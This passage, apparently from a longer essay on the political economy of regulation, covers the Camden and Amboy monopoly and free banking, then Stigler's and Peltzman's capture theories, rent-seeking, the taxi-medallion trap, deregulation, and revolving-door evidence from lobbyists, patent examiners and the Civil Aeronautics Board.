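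The companies used some of their income to protect the monopoly. Rutgers University Libraries' *The State of Camden and Amboy* recounts that they influenced elections and controlled several newspapers, and that people began to call New Jersey "the State of Camden and Amboy". Passengers complained about high fares, and the railroad was slow to lay a second track, which made accidents more common. In 1848 the economist Henry Carey accused the companies of hiding profits to cheat the state of its share. One official inquiry cleared them and another found only careless bookkeeping. The companies refused to let Carey see their books, and the directors later ordered the early records destroyed.

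New Jersey eventually removed its own financial reason to keep rivals out. An act of 1854, quoted in an 1867 decision of the Supreme Court of New Jersey, allowed competing lines after 1 January 1869 without affecting the state's shares or the duties it collected.

### Charters as political favours

When a legislature sells charters, the money pays for roads or schools, but politicians can also exchange charters for political support. In New York, the Albany Regency, a political group led by the future president Martin Van Buren, gave bank charters only to its allies, and the bankers helped fund its control of the state. Much of the charters' value went to the Regency, so New York's low revenue from banks does not show that the charters were worth little.

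Wallis (2006), in *The Concept of Systematic Corruption in American History*, treats the Regency as a classic case of "systematic corruption", in which politicians create rents by restricting entry to a trade and use them to secure supporters' loyalty. He contrasts this with venal corruption, in which private interests buy favours from officials. Politicians start systematic corruption to stay in power, and it need not involve a bribe or break any law.

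In 2009 work that Bogart summarises, Douglass North, Wallis and Barry Weingast extended this idea to most societies in history. In what they call a limited-access order, the ruling coalition controls who may enter valuable markets and who may take part in politics. Powerful people receive rents that they would lose if the regime fell, so they have a reason to support it. In an open-access order, the rulers do not restrict entry in this way, and political and economic competition keeps society stable. The theory helps to explain why rulers may keep a wasteful monopoly, since by ending it they could lose the loyalty of people able to overthrow them.

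### General incorporation and free banking

American states had borrowed heavily to invest in banks, canals and railroads. A depression began in 1839, and by 1842 eight states and the territory of Florida had defaulted. Between 1841 and 1852 twelve states wrote new constitutions. Eight of these required general incorporation laws, under which anyone could form a corporation by meeting fixed conditions and completing an administrative procedure. Nine states barred their legislatures from creating corporations by special act.

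Free banking laws applied the same principle to banks, beginning with Michigan in 1837 and New York in 1838. Banking was "free" in the sense that founders no longer needed their own act of the legislature to open a bank. But they typically had to deposit bonds or other approved assets with a state official as backing for their notes, and to exchange the notes for coin on demand.

Wallis saw general laws as strong because they left politicians with less to sell. A general law makes a charter nearly worthless as a favour, since the next applicant can have one too, whereas a bribery law tries to catch officials who trade in charters.

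Some of the new free banks failed badly. Michigan accepted mortgages as backing for notes, promoters overvalued the land, and the state let banks stop paying out coin in the same year that it opened up banking. Most of Michigan's free banks closed within about two years, leaving people with worthless notes. Elsewhere, free banks failed when the bonds behind their notes lost value. A legislature examining each proposal might have rejected some of these banks, but such scrutiny did not guarantee safety either. Georgia's Central Bank, which the state had used to finance a railroad, also failed. Michigan's main mistakes were setting poor conditions and inspecting banks poorly, and a state could correct both without choosing who could open a bank.

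General laws did not end favours. The Camden and Amboy kept its monopoly until 1869 because its contract with the state was still in force. Cuéllar and Stephenson (2022), in *Taming Systemic Corruption*, study the American struggle against corruption mainly between 1865 and 1941, well after the reforms. Wallis would classify much of that corruption as venal. But his claim that the reforms eliminated systematic corruption seems too strong, because his own definition includes tariffs that politicians use to reward supporters, and the United States kept high tariffs for decades after the Civil War.

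States also kept making money from corporations. In the late nineteenth century New Jersey relaxed its general law so that companies could merge and own shares in one another. *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929* (Grandy, 1989) describes this as a trade for incorporation fees and franchise taxes. The state now profited by incorporating as many companies as possible, but many of them used the new freedom to combine with competitors. More than half of the country's large industrial mergers between 1895 and 1904 took place under New Jersey law.

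It is also uncertain how much economic growth open entry caused. Bogart points out that northern manufacturers helped to end the East India monopoly after growing rich and influential, so growth may have led to open entry as well as resulted from it.

### Privileges and open permissions

Legislatures used the word "charter" both for the Baltimore banks' protected position and for the papers of an ordinary company under a general law. "Licence" has the same ambiguity. A privilege belongs to named parties, and its value depends on the state's refusal to give it to others. An open permission, such as a rule-bound licence, gives its holder no right to keep out the next qualified applicant. The two can usually be distinguished by whether that applicant can also get one. A qualified banker in New York could open a bank after 1838, while no qualification would have helped a new applicant in Baltimore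 before 1835.

The Bank of England's first charter is a harder case because it named one corporation but did not stop Parliament from chartering another, as the Land Bank's promoters showed. Until the privilege became exclusive in 1697, it was a favour that others could also seek, much like a discretionary licence today.

The merchants' plan of 1730 is a harder case still. Any trader could have obtained a licence, but a private company would have set the fee. In the numerical example, a fee of 40 a unit would make buyers pay the monopoly price of 60, just as the tax of 40 did, even though the company refused nobody a licence.

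## Why firms seek regulation and governments supply it

By the mid-twentieth century, the US government was protecting many firms from competition and charging them little or nothing for it. Federal agencies decided which airlines could fly between two cities and which companies could carry freight by truck between states. The need for revenue, which explains the soap monopoly and the Bank of England's charter, cannot explain these rules.

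### The public-interest view

Most economists of the time thought governments regulated to correct market failures, such as a monopolist's high prices, factory smoke, or medicines whose quality patients cannot judge. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) traces this view to the British economist Cecil Pigou. In its simple form, the view uses an account of what governments should do to explain what they actually do.

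The evidence did not fit well with the idea that regulation corrects market failures. Trucking had many small firms and no obvious market failure, yet regulation raised its prices, according to Brookings' *Summary of the Papers* (1989). Regulators had a good reason to act in electricity, where suppliers were local monopolies, but the Chicago economist George Stigler and his colleague Claire Friedland found no evidence that regulation had lowered prices for consumers.

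Stigler then asked why governments kept rules that failed to achieve their stated purpose. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he answered that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought the same theory could explain those too.

### What an industry can get from the state

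Stigler began with the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has, and listed four ways for an industry to profit from it. An industry can ask for money. US airlines, for instance, collected $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies up to 1968, even for flights without mail. It can ask the state to keep out new firms. It can seek rules that hold back substitutes or promote complements. For example, butter producers want margarine restricted, and airlines want subsidised airports. It can also ask the state to fix prices, which helps when there are too many firms for a private cartel to hold together.

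Cash subsidies attract new firms, which then claim a share. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners preferred quotas on imported oil. By his figures, the quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year, while $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. But existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refinery.

Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, had not let in a single new long-distance carrier since its creation in 1938. New banks needed federal deposit insurance, and the agency that granted it had cut the rate of entry by 60%. Sam Peltzman had studied bank entry as Stigler's doctoral student. Stigler, who then still believed that regulation usually had no effect, told him to come back in six months "with the right answer", as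 Peltzman recalls in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Peltzman's answer did not change, and Stigler eventually gave in.

Stigler thought industries got only part of what they wanted from regulation. Hearings and delays cost money, and outsiders such as small towns wanting a television station or a railway line have to be satisfied. Political influence also depends on more than a firm's sales. For example, the smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, while the largest received only 3.8%. An industry's biggest firms may therefore gain less from regulation than its small ones.

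### Organised producers and scattered consumers

Democracies often do not side with buyers, even though buyers usually outnumber sellers. Stigler explained this by drawing on Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake will organise more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake.

In the earlier numerical example, suppose the quantities are in thousands of units and the prices in dollars. A monopoly then gives the firm $1.6 million a year and costs buyers $2.4 million. If there are 40,000 buyers, each loses $60 on average. Finding out about the rule, joining a campaign and writing to a politician could easily cost a buyer more than that. Buyers who do nothing also get the lower price if the campaign succeeds, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. The firm keeps the whole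 $1.6 million, so it would find it worthwhile to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on lobbying.

Producers have the same problem when there are many of them. A small farmer gains from a higher wheat price whether or not he paid towards the campaign for it. Olson argued that many lobbying organisations attract members by selling them something useful, such as insurance or technical advice, and fund their lobbying from the proceeds. Stigler noted that nobody had tested this idea, and admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave. He offered only a "plausible" conjecture that concentrated industries would spend more on seeking legislation.

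Politicians supply regulation in return for votes, money or help with campaigns. A member of Congress who votes against favours for ten industries makes ten determined enemies. The people who benefit from those votes will barely notice, and Stigler doubted that anyone could win office on their support alone.

### Stigler's two tests

By the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks. Railroads feared trucks most on short routes, so Stigler expected the strictest limits in states where rail journeys were short. He expected looser limits where many farmers owned trucks and where the roads could bear heavy loads.

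The data for four-wheel trucks in 48 states agreed with all three predictions, which together accounted for about half of the variation in weight limits. A state where the average rail journey was 100 miles longer allowed roughly 2,900 pounds more per truck, other things being equal. The results for six-wheel trucks were weaker, and the effect of road quality was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Stigler's most direct evidence of the railroads' influence came from Texas and Louisiana. Both states limited a truck to a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

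This is decent evidence that economic interests affected the rules, but weaker evidence that an industry acquires its own regulation, because the regulated industry was trucking and the railroads were its competitors. A state concerned only with protecting its roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better surfaces.

Stigler's other test used the dates when states began licensing eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians. He predicted that an occupation would win licensing earlier in states where it was larger and more concentrated in cities, because it would have more votes and could organise more easily. Every statistically significant result was in the direction he predicted, but more than half were not significant. For embalmers, the two factors explained less than 1% of the variation in licensing dates.

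Stigler also compared licensed with unlicensed professions. People in licensed professions earned more, averaging $8,741 a year against $5,768, and fewer of them worked for an employer who might oppose licensing. But licensing may have raised their earnings, and Stigler had to assume that the gap existed before licensing. The licensed group also included physicians, dentists and pharmacists, whose mistakes can kill and whose skill customers cannot easily judge, so a government acting in the public interest might have licensed much the same professions.

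Stigler himself claimed only "a modicum of additional support" from the comparison. Cary Coglianese, writing in ProMarket, the University of Chicago's online magazine, called the analysis crude and pointed out that Stigler never checked whether his results would hold if he changed his method slightly. *Capturing Regulatory Reality* adds that Stigler failed to rule out the public-interest theory and wrongly suggested that business control of regulation is almost an iron law.

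### Peltzman's vote-seeking politician

Stigler's theory that industries acquire their regulation does not easily explain why American regulators made railroads run passenger trains at a loss. The legal scholar Richard Posner raised this objection as soon as the theory appeared. Peltzman answered it in 1976 with a model in which a politician needs support from both the industry and its customers.

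The politician chooses a price p to maximise political support, M(p, π), where π is the industry's profit. Support falls when the price rises, because buyers resent it, and rises with profit, because the industry is grateful. Profit itself depends on the price. The politician keeps raising the price until the support gained from a little more profit just equals the support lost from the higher price:

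(∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = −∂M/∂p

Both ∂M/∂π and the right-hand side are positive, so dπ/dp must be positive too. Profit is therefore still rising with price at the price the politician chooses. Profit stops rising at the monopoly price, so the politician's price must be lower.

In the numerical example, raising the price from 59 to 60 increases the monopolist's profit by only 1, from 1,599 to 1,600, but costs buyers about 40. A politician who cares at all about buyers' votes will refuse the industry that last increase. By contrast, raising the price from the competitive level of 20 to 21 gives the industry 79 and costs buyers 79.5. If the industry is better organised than buyers, so that a dollar of profit wins more support than a dollar of buyers' losses destroys, the politician gains support by allowing the increase.

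The table shows the result if support equals profit plus some fraction of the buyers' surplus.

| Weight on buyers' surplus | Price chosen | Industry profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 |
| One third | 52 | 1,536 | 1,152 |
| Two thirds | 40 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 3,200 |

The top row corresponds to Stigler's statement taken literally, and the bottom row describes a politician who cares only about the public. Peltzman expected most regulation to fall between them. He also expected politicians to spread the benefits, for example by letting railroads charge more for some services if they kept running others that voters wanted.

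The model also predicts which industries attract regulation. A competitive industry can gain a great deal from a higher price, as can a monopolist's customers from a lower one. Where a few firms already charge something in between, a politician has less to offer either side. Trucking, which was competitive, and electricity, a monopoly, both fit this prediction well. But Stigler and Friedland's finding that regulation did not measurably lower electricity prices is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's model too, since his politician should have lowered them at least a little.

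Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, extended the theory in 1983 by treating politics as a contest between groups that press for favours and groups that resist paying for them. In the example, the first favour costs buyers barely more than the industry gains from it, while the last costs them about 40 times what the industry gains. As this waste grows, the losers have more reason to fight and the winners have less reason to press. Becker therefore expected regulation to be more common where it corrects a real market failure, because an industry can then gain without doing others much harm. This brings his predictions closer to those of the public-interest view, although he still expected well-organised groups to get more than their share.

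### What rivals spend to win a rent

Economists originally counted only the deadweight loss of 800 as a monopoly's social cost and treated the rent of 1,600 as a transfer from buyers to the firm. Those who applied this method to whole countries got very small figures. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* puts Arnold Harberger's estimate for the United States in the 1950s at about 0.1% of national output.

Gordon Tullock objected in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) that people use up resources in pursuing or preventing transfers. Burglary transfers property, but burglars spend time and tools on it, and householders buy locks. Similarly, a firm that hopes for a monopoly hires lobbyists and lawyers who could have done something useful. If rivals together spend the whole 1,600 trying to win the monopoly, the social loss rises from 800 to 2,400. That equals everything buyers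 lose, since the rivals on average gain nothing.

Anne Krueger named this activity rent-seeking in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). It means spending resources to obtain or keep a government-created rent instead of producing something. She studied licences to import goods, which many poor countries limited strictly. Where officials allocated licences in proportion to a factory's capacity, owners built extra capacity and left it idle. Where they allocated them in proportion to the amount each importer applied for, too many small importers went into business. Where officials could choose who got licences, firms moved to the capital, hired officials' relatives or paid bribes.

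Krueger estimated that rents were worth 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, with import licences accounting for about 70% of the total. For Turkey in 1968, she estimated that import licences alone were worth about 15% of national output. She looked at a sample of goods that had cost importers 1,443 million lira, including duties, and added a 50% mark-up for the normal costs of wholesaling. The goods sold for 1,404 million lira more than this marked-up cost. The sample covered only a tenth of imports, and the result depends heavily on the mark-up. A 100% mark-up would have reduced the estimate for Turkey to about 7.5%.

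These figures measure the value of the rents, so they are an upper bound on what people spent to get them, as Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) notes. The same caution applies to *Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984), which assumed that waste equaled rents and put it at 30% to 45% of India's national output.

The share of a rent that rivals spend competing for it depends on how many there are and how evenly matched they are. In a model that Tullock published in 1980, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two equal rivals for the rent of 1,600 will spend 400 each, so half of the rent is left and the total social loss is 1,600. With four rivals, each spends 300 and the loss rises to 2,000. With ten, each spends 144 and the loss is 2,240. Unequal connections reduce the waste. If each dollar from one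 of two rivals counts as much as four from the other, each spends only 256, because the weaker rival has little chance of winning and the stronger one has little need to spend more. A corrupt system with an obvious winner may therefore waste less than an open contest.

The loss also depends on where the money goes. A winning bid at auction goes to the treasury, which can use it. A bribe is a transfer too, so the soap-makers' payments to the Earl of Portland wasted less than the same sum spent on lawyers. Krueger added that lucrative bribes can lead people to compete for government posts, for instance by collecting degrees they would not otherwise want, so some of the waste happens years before anyone pays a bribe.

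### The transitional gains trap

In 1975 Tullock explained why a privilege can survive after its holders have stopped making unusual profits. Suppose the owner of the monopoly in the example sells it, and investors expect a return of 5% a year. Its income of 1,600 a year is then worth 32,000. A buyer who pays that much earns only an ordinary return, so the original owner has taken the whole gain. But if the state then opens the trade to competition, the buyer loses 32,000, and so will fight hard to prevent it. Holcombe (2019), in *Transitional gains and rent extraction*, describes the same result for any asset that people must own to receive a rent.

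New York's taxis became the standard example. The city has limited their number since 1937 and requires each to carry a medallion, a metal plate that its owner can sell. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, put the price of one medallion at $1.26 million in about 2013, up more than 2,700% since 1975, which implies a 1975 price of around $45,000. Many owners had bought at the higher prices, often with borrowed money, and earned no more than they might have from another investment.

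In principle, passengers could buy the owners out. Opening the trade in the numerical example would benefit buyers by 2,400 a year, worth 48,000 at 5%, so they could pay the owner 32,000 and still gain. But somebody would have to collect the money from thousands of people who each have little at stake. The British economist John Kay argued in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* that phasing out the medallions would not avoid the loss either, because nobody pays much for an asset that is certain to lose its value. He thought the harm was irreversible, and praised a plan in Dublin to give new taxi licences to existing operators, who could sell them to newcomers.

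Later events in both cities give reason to doubt that the trap is permanent. Ireland's High Court struck down the Dublin plan in 2000, and the government then opened the trade to any qualified driver. In New York, the medallion protected only the right to pick up passengers who hailed a cab in the street. Rides ordered through Uber's app counted as booked in advance, and the city did not then limit the number of cars providing them. By 2018 medallions were selling for around $200,000. People who had sold near the top kept their gains, but Living Economics records that lenders foreclosed on many owners whose medallions had become worth less than their loans.

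### Payment for leaving firms alone

Owners of valuable property are also easy to threaten. Fred McChesney, an economist and lawyer, argued in 1987 that politicians can profit from regulation without passing any. He called this rent extraction. A politician proposes a law that would hurt an industry, and the industry pays, usually through campaign contributions, to have it withdrawn.

Suppose the monopolist in the example faces a bill to cap its price at 40. The cap would cut its profit from 1,600 to 1,200 a year, so it would pay up to 400 a year to stop the bill. Buyers would gain 1,000 a year from the cap, but they are poorly organised and may never hear of it. Firms in competitive industries can face such threats too. A firm that has just built an expensive factory cannot move it, and would pay to avoid a ruinous rule.

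One of McChesney's examples was the used-car trade. Congress told the Federal Trade Commission in 1975 to write rules for the trade, then voted down the resulting rule in 1982, after car dealers had given money to many members. This fits his theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that members in 1975 wanted to protect buyers and dealers later lobbied against the rule. To tell the two apart, one would need to know whether anyone in Congress had wanted the rule only as a threat.

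Permits offer regular opportunities for this kind of pressure. *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption* (2018) argues that political insiders can raise money by threatening to restrict permits or offering to loosen them, since they can change the rules more easily than anyone else. A discretionary licence that needs renewing every few years makes such threats easy. Threatening the holder of a rule-bound licence is harder, because the official would first have to change the criteria for everyone. The theory also makes contributions harder to interpret, since a firm that gives money to politicians may be buying a favour or paying to be left alone.

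### The problem of deregulation

Deregulation was an early setback for Stigler's theory that regulation exists to serve organised producers. Congress began to remove controls on airline fares and routes in 1978 and opened interstate trucking to more competition in 1980. If the theory were right, airlines and trucking firms should have been able to keep the regulation.

Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, replied that the theory does predict deregulation once a rule no longer produces enough rent to be worth defending. He thought this had happened with airlines. The Civil Aeronautics Board had kept fares high but could not stop airlines from competing by adding flights. The average share of seats filled fell from 63% in the 1950s to 48% in the early 1970s, and the cost of flying empty seats used up the profit. By his account, the airlines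 had little left to protect by 1978. He explained railroad deregulation similarly, since the railroads had at first gained from regulation but later went bankrupt under it.

Peltzman conceded that trucking did not fit. Its unionised workers earned over 30% more than they otherwise would have, and their advantage was growing when Congress deregulated the industry. The public-interest view does not explain trucking well either, because the industry had shown little sign of market failure when regulation began and its technology had not changed much by the time regulation ended. Of the industries he examined, Peltzman thought only long-distance telephone service clearly supported the public-interest view. Microwave links had made competition practical, and regulators let competitors in.

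Two economists who discussed the paper, Roger Noll and Michael Levine, disputed even the cases that Peltzman counted as successes. They argued that the rewards of airline regulation had been rising, and that the railroads had lost money for years before anyone deregulated them. The second objection is serious, since a theory that allows for a delay of any length is hard to prove wrong.

Peltzman recounts in his essay for Lancieri and colleagues that in 1971 he sat on a White House committee planning an earlier attempt at trucking reform. The truckers and the Teamsters, their drivers' union, lobbied hard against the plan, while the businesses that paid for shipping and stood to gain did almost nothing. Gerald Ford, then leader of the House Republicans, told the committee that nearly every House member had truckers and a union branch in their district, and the plan failed. Four years later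 Ford was president and wanted a reform bill within 18 months. Peltzman attributes the change mainly to inflation, which made falling prices politically valuable, and to the billions that Congress was spending to rescue bankrupt railroads.

Others give more credit to persuasion. McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* summarises Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's history of deregulation, in which politicians used public hearings to expose agencies that were protecting industry. Economists' research helped them, as did reformers such as Alfred Kahn, who became head of the Civil Aeronautics Board. Senator Edward Kennedy's hearings showed the cost of airline regulation to people who had never thought about it, which reduced the ignorance that Stigler's theory relied on. Peltzman's model can allow for this by giving buyers more weight, but unless someone can measure that weight beforehand,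 the model can explain either outcome.

The new environmental and safety rules of the 1970s raised a different problem, because the affected industries mostly fought them. In the same essay, Peltzman therefore separates the creation of a regulation from its later operation. He now accepts that industries often resist new regulation, and that economists lack a good theory of when it begins or ends. He keeps the claim that, once an agency exists, the industry will strongly influence what it does. For example, Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that oversaw the railroads, in 1887 after farmers and merchants complained about railroad rates. Historians still disagree about how much the railroads themselves wanted it. In 1935 Congress gave the agency power over trucks as well, and it then refused many new trucking firms permission to compete.

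## What counts as regulatory capture and how it is shown

Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from its results, writing in 1975 that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". By this reasoning, if a rule enriched an industry, its makers probably meant it to. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, cite the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

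Yackee (2022) argues in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* that groups that fail to get what they want from a regulator are more likely to call the process captured. She used data on 41 rules and guidance documents from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States.

### Definition and proof

Carpenter and Moss define capture as an industry's repeatedly turning regulation, through its own intent and action, away from the public interest and toward the industry's. This can happen in the law itself or in how an agency applies it. They use "industry" partly as shorthand, since a trade union or another interest group can also capture a rule. On that reading, the railroads that wanted strict weight limits on trucks could have captured trucking regulation.

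Anyone who alleges capture then has three things to show:

- an account of the public interest that is "defeasible", meaning that evidence or argument could prove it wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
- intent and action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

The claim that an agency "should have served the public" is too vague to refute unless it says what that required, such as keeping fares as low as safe operation allowed. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether to measure the public interest by economists' calculations of gains and losses or by what democratic majorities repeatedly decide. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This standard works well for judging an agency, but it cannot detect capture of Congress itself.

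Many claims of capture offer no evidence of intent and action. Showing a motive is not enough, because almost any firm would like rules that favour it. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases, though they think false diagnoses are currently much more common. Industries also have good reason to hide what they do, so failing to prove capture is only weak evidence that none took place.

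### What capture is not

Lobbying is an attempt to influence policy, and it often fails. It can also improve policy, for instance when a manufacturer shows officials that a proposed test does not work. It leads to capture only if it repeatedly succeeds at the public's expense.

Agencies also make mistakes. An agency that underestimates a danger will write a rule that is too easy on the industry, even if no company asked for it. But honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the industry too, so a long series of mistakes that all help it would be a reason to look for industry pressure.

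Sometimes a regulator agrees with an industry because the industry is right, or because nearly everyone wants the same thing. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from new competitors. Writers have often treated this as a classic case of capture, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence of capture, according to Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. Listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

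Finally, a legislature may write a law for an industry's benefit from the start. Maryland promised in the 1810s to charter no new banks in Baltimore, so an official who turned away an applicant was carrying out the law and had not been captured. The banks might have captured the legislature, which got a road and money for schools in return for its promise. To establish that, one would have to show that the public lost by the bargain and that the banks had pushed for those terms.

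### Kinds of capture

Stigler's tests concerned the truck limits and the licensing laws, which legislatures passed. Earlier writers on capture, such as the political scientists Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein, worried more about agencies that grew close to the firms they supervised. The remedies differ because a legislature can replace the heads of a captured agency or narrow its powers, but a captured statute remains in force until the legislature changes it, which the industry will oppose.

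Regulators may depend on an industry for information. If only the manufacturer of a valve knows how often the valve fails, the regulator has to ask the manufacturer. The political scientist Nolan McCarty showed that in complex fields this dependence can tilt decisions toward industry even when regulators are trying to serve the public. The result may still be better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Dependence makes capture easier because a company can withhold or distort what it knows, but it counts as capture only once a company does so.

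The legal scholar James Kwak describes another route, cultural capture, in which regulators absorb the industry's view of the world until they sincerely believe that helping the industry helps the public. An official captured in this way would explain their reasons much as an official persuaded by good arguments would. Carpenter and Moss therefore demand the same proof as for any other kind of capture, including proof that firms deliberately set out to shape opinion for their own benefit. This standard seems right in principle but hard to meet, because ideas also spread through universities and newspapers that no single industry controls.

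Capture can also strengthen or weaken rules. Stigler described industries that obtain rules to keep out competitors. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, an industry gets officials to relax rules or stop enforcing them. They believe this is now the more common kind, because many modern rules concern health, safety and the environment, and firms generally want such rules to be cheaper to follow. Richard Posner thinks the word "capture" has outlived its usefulness for this reason. But the word can cover both kinds as long as people do not assume that both have the same remedy. Repealing a rule that exists only to exclude competitors ends the harm, while repealing a safety rule that the industry has already weakened gives the industry the rest of what it wanted.

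Capture also varies in degree. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if a regulation's benefits, minus its costs and the loss that capture causes, are still high enough to justify keeping it, and strong if they are not. Suppose a regulation has benefits of 100 and costs of 60, and is worth keeping whenever its net benefit is above zero. If capture causes a loss of 25, the public still gains 15 and should try to reduce the capture without giving up the regulation. If the loss is 50, the public is worse off by 10 and would be better off with no regulation or a completely new one. Even a small amount of influence can count as strong capture if the regulation was barely worthwhile without it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare, but their evidence comes mostly from American agencies.

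### What lobbyists' connections are worth

Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) surveyed the ways industries might influence regulators, including jobs, information and threats. He called empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce". Moss and Carpenter later thought this was still broadly true, though becoming less so. Some of the best evidence concerns the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the industries that deal with it.

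*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) studied former congressional staff who had become lobbyists. These lobbyists may earn a lot because they know powerful politicians, or because they are able and understand how government works. To separate the two explanations, the paper looked at what happened when a lobbyist's former boss left Congress. The departure would remove much of the connection's value without changing the lobbyist's knowledge or ability.

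They used the reports that American lobbying firms had to file every six months between 1998 and 2008. In simplified form, they estimated

log(revenue) = α + βP + other factors

where α is a constant for each lobbyist, which accounts for lasting differences in ability, and P is the number of the lobbyist's former bosses who are still in office. The other factors include experience and the fortunes of each party in each chamber. The estimate of β therefore comes from comparing lobbyists who lost a connection with similar lobbyists who kept theirs.

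Lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% when the senator they had worked for left office, a loss of about $182,000 a year for the median former staffer. Revenue had not been declining beforehand, and three years later it was still about 20% lower. The loss was 36% if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee, but there was no measurable loss if the senator had sat on neither Finance nor Appropriations. Losing a connection to a House member had no clear effect on average.

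This is strong evidence that clients pay for connections, even though only 88 lobbyists lost their connection to a senator. It is much weaker evidence of capture, because Blanes i Vidal and colleagues had no direct evidence of what clients got for their money. A client might be buying a changed vote, a chance to present a good argument, or a meeting that achieved nothing. The study was also about Congress, not regulatory agencies.

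### Patent examiners and their future employers

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, observed official decisions directly. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether to grant patents, and many later take better-paid jobs at the law firms that file the applications. The office assigns applications roughly at random within specialised units, so examiners cannot easily choose strong applications from a firm they hope to join. Examiners can see the firm's name on the correspondence.

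The researchers linked about a million patent decisions to the examiners' later jobs. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower figure is more convincing because it compares how the same examiner treated the future employer and other firms, and also accounts for differences between firms. It amounts to an increase of about 8.5 percentage points in the grant rate, which was 63% across all applications.

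Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether examiners had favoured their future employers simply because they liked those firms' work. They looked at firms that had not hired the examiner but had offices in the same postal area as the one that did. Examiners favoured those firms too, by about 5 percentage points. Those who left also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to look for work, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The leniency was greater in years when firms were hiring many examiners. These results fit a hope of future employment better than admiration for one firm.

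The leniency seems to have lowered standards. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, and citations are a common though rough measure of an invention's quality.

By Carpenter and Moss's definition, the study gives good evidence of a shift away from the public interest, but little evidence of the industry's intent. Law firms advertise the former examiners on their staff, but this may only mean that clients value their expertise. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that they found no explicit deals, and that an unspoken understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern. They also decline to recommend banning examiners from joining law firms. A ban could discourage able people from joining the patent office, and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder.

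Results differ at other agencies. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite studies of bank examiners that tended not to find capture. They also cite one showing that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission hired the agency's tougher lawyers, which suggests that being tough can impress a future employer. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise concludes that the effects vary by agency.

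How officials are chosen may matter as much as the jobs they take afterwards. *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) compared American states and found that policies favoured consumers more where voters elected the regulators. Voters choose a governor on many issues, so a regulator the governor appoints has less to fear from consumers. This does not show that appointed regulators are captured, because low prices may please today's voters but leave too little money for investment.

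### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Carpenter and Moss think airline entry regulation comes closest of any American case to meeting their standard. Stigler had noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board refused to admit new long-distance carriers, which it did from 1938 until deregulation began in 1978. Between 1950 and 1974 the Board turned away all 79 companies that applied to start scheduled service.

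The Board had no authority over flights within a single state, so critics compared fares on those flights with fares on the routes it regulated. In the mid-1970s, a 338-mile flight between Los Angeles and San Francisco cost about $19, while a 399-mile flight between Boston and Washington, which the Board regulated, cost about $42. The Board's defenders replied, correctly, that California had better weather and heavier traffic. But airlines within California and Texas also fitted more seats into each plane and filled more of them. Airlines regulated by the Board had less reason to cut costs, because they could not use the savings to attract customers with lower fares.

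If the public interest means the lowest fares consistent with safe and reliable service, policy clearly departed from it. The case is less clear under the Board's statute, in which Congress directed the Board to promote the industry and to allow competition only as far as the sound development of air transport required. Some of the blame therefore belongs to Congress.

There is also some evidence of intent and action. The airlines' trade association had campaigned for the 1938 law. In 1971 three large carriers asked to coordinate cuts in their cross-country flights, and the Board agreed. Neither fact proves that airline pressure caused forty years of refusals, since many officials sincerely believed that open competition would ruin the industry. Carpenter and Moss call proof of this "elusive". Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, told a Senate hearing in 1975 that he blamed the Board's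 broad discretion and how the Board used it. Discretionary licensing does make capture easier, but Baker was giving an opinion about the cause.

### The Interstate Commerce Commission

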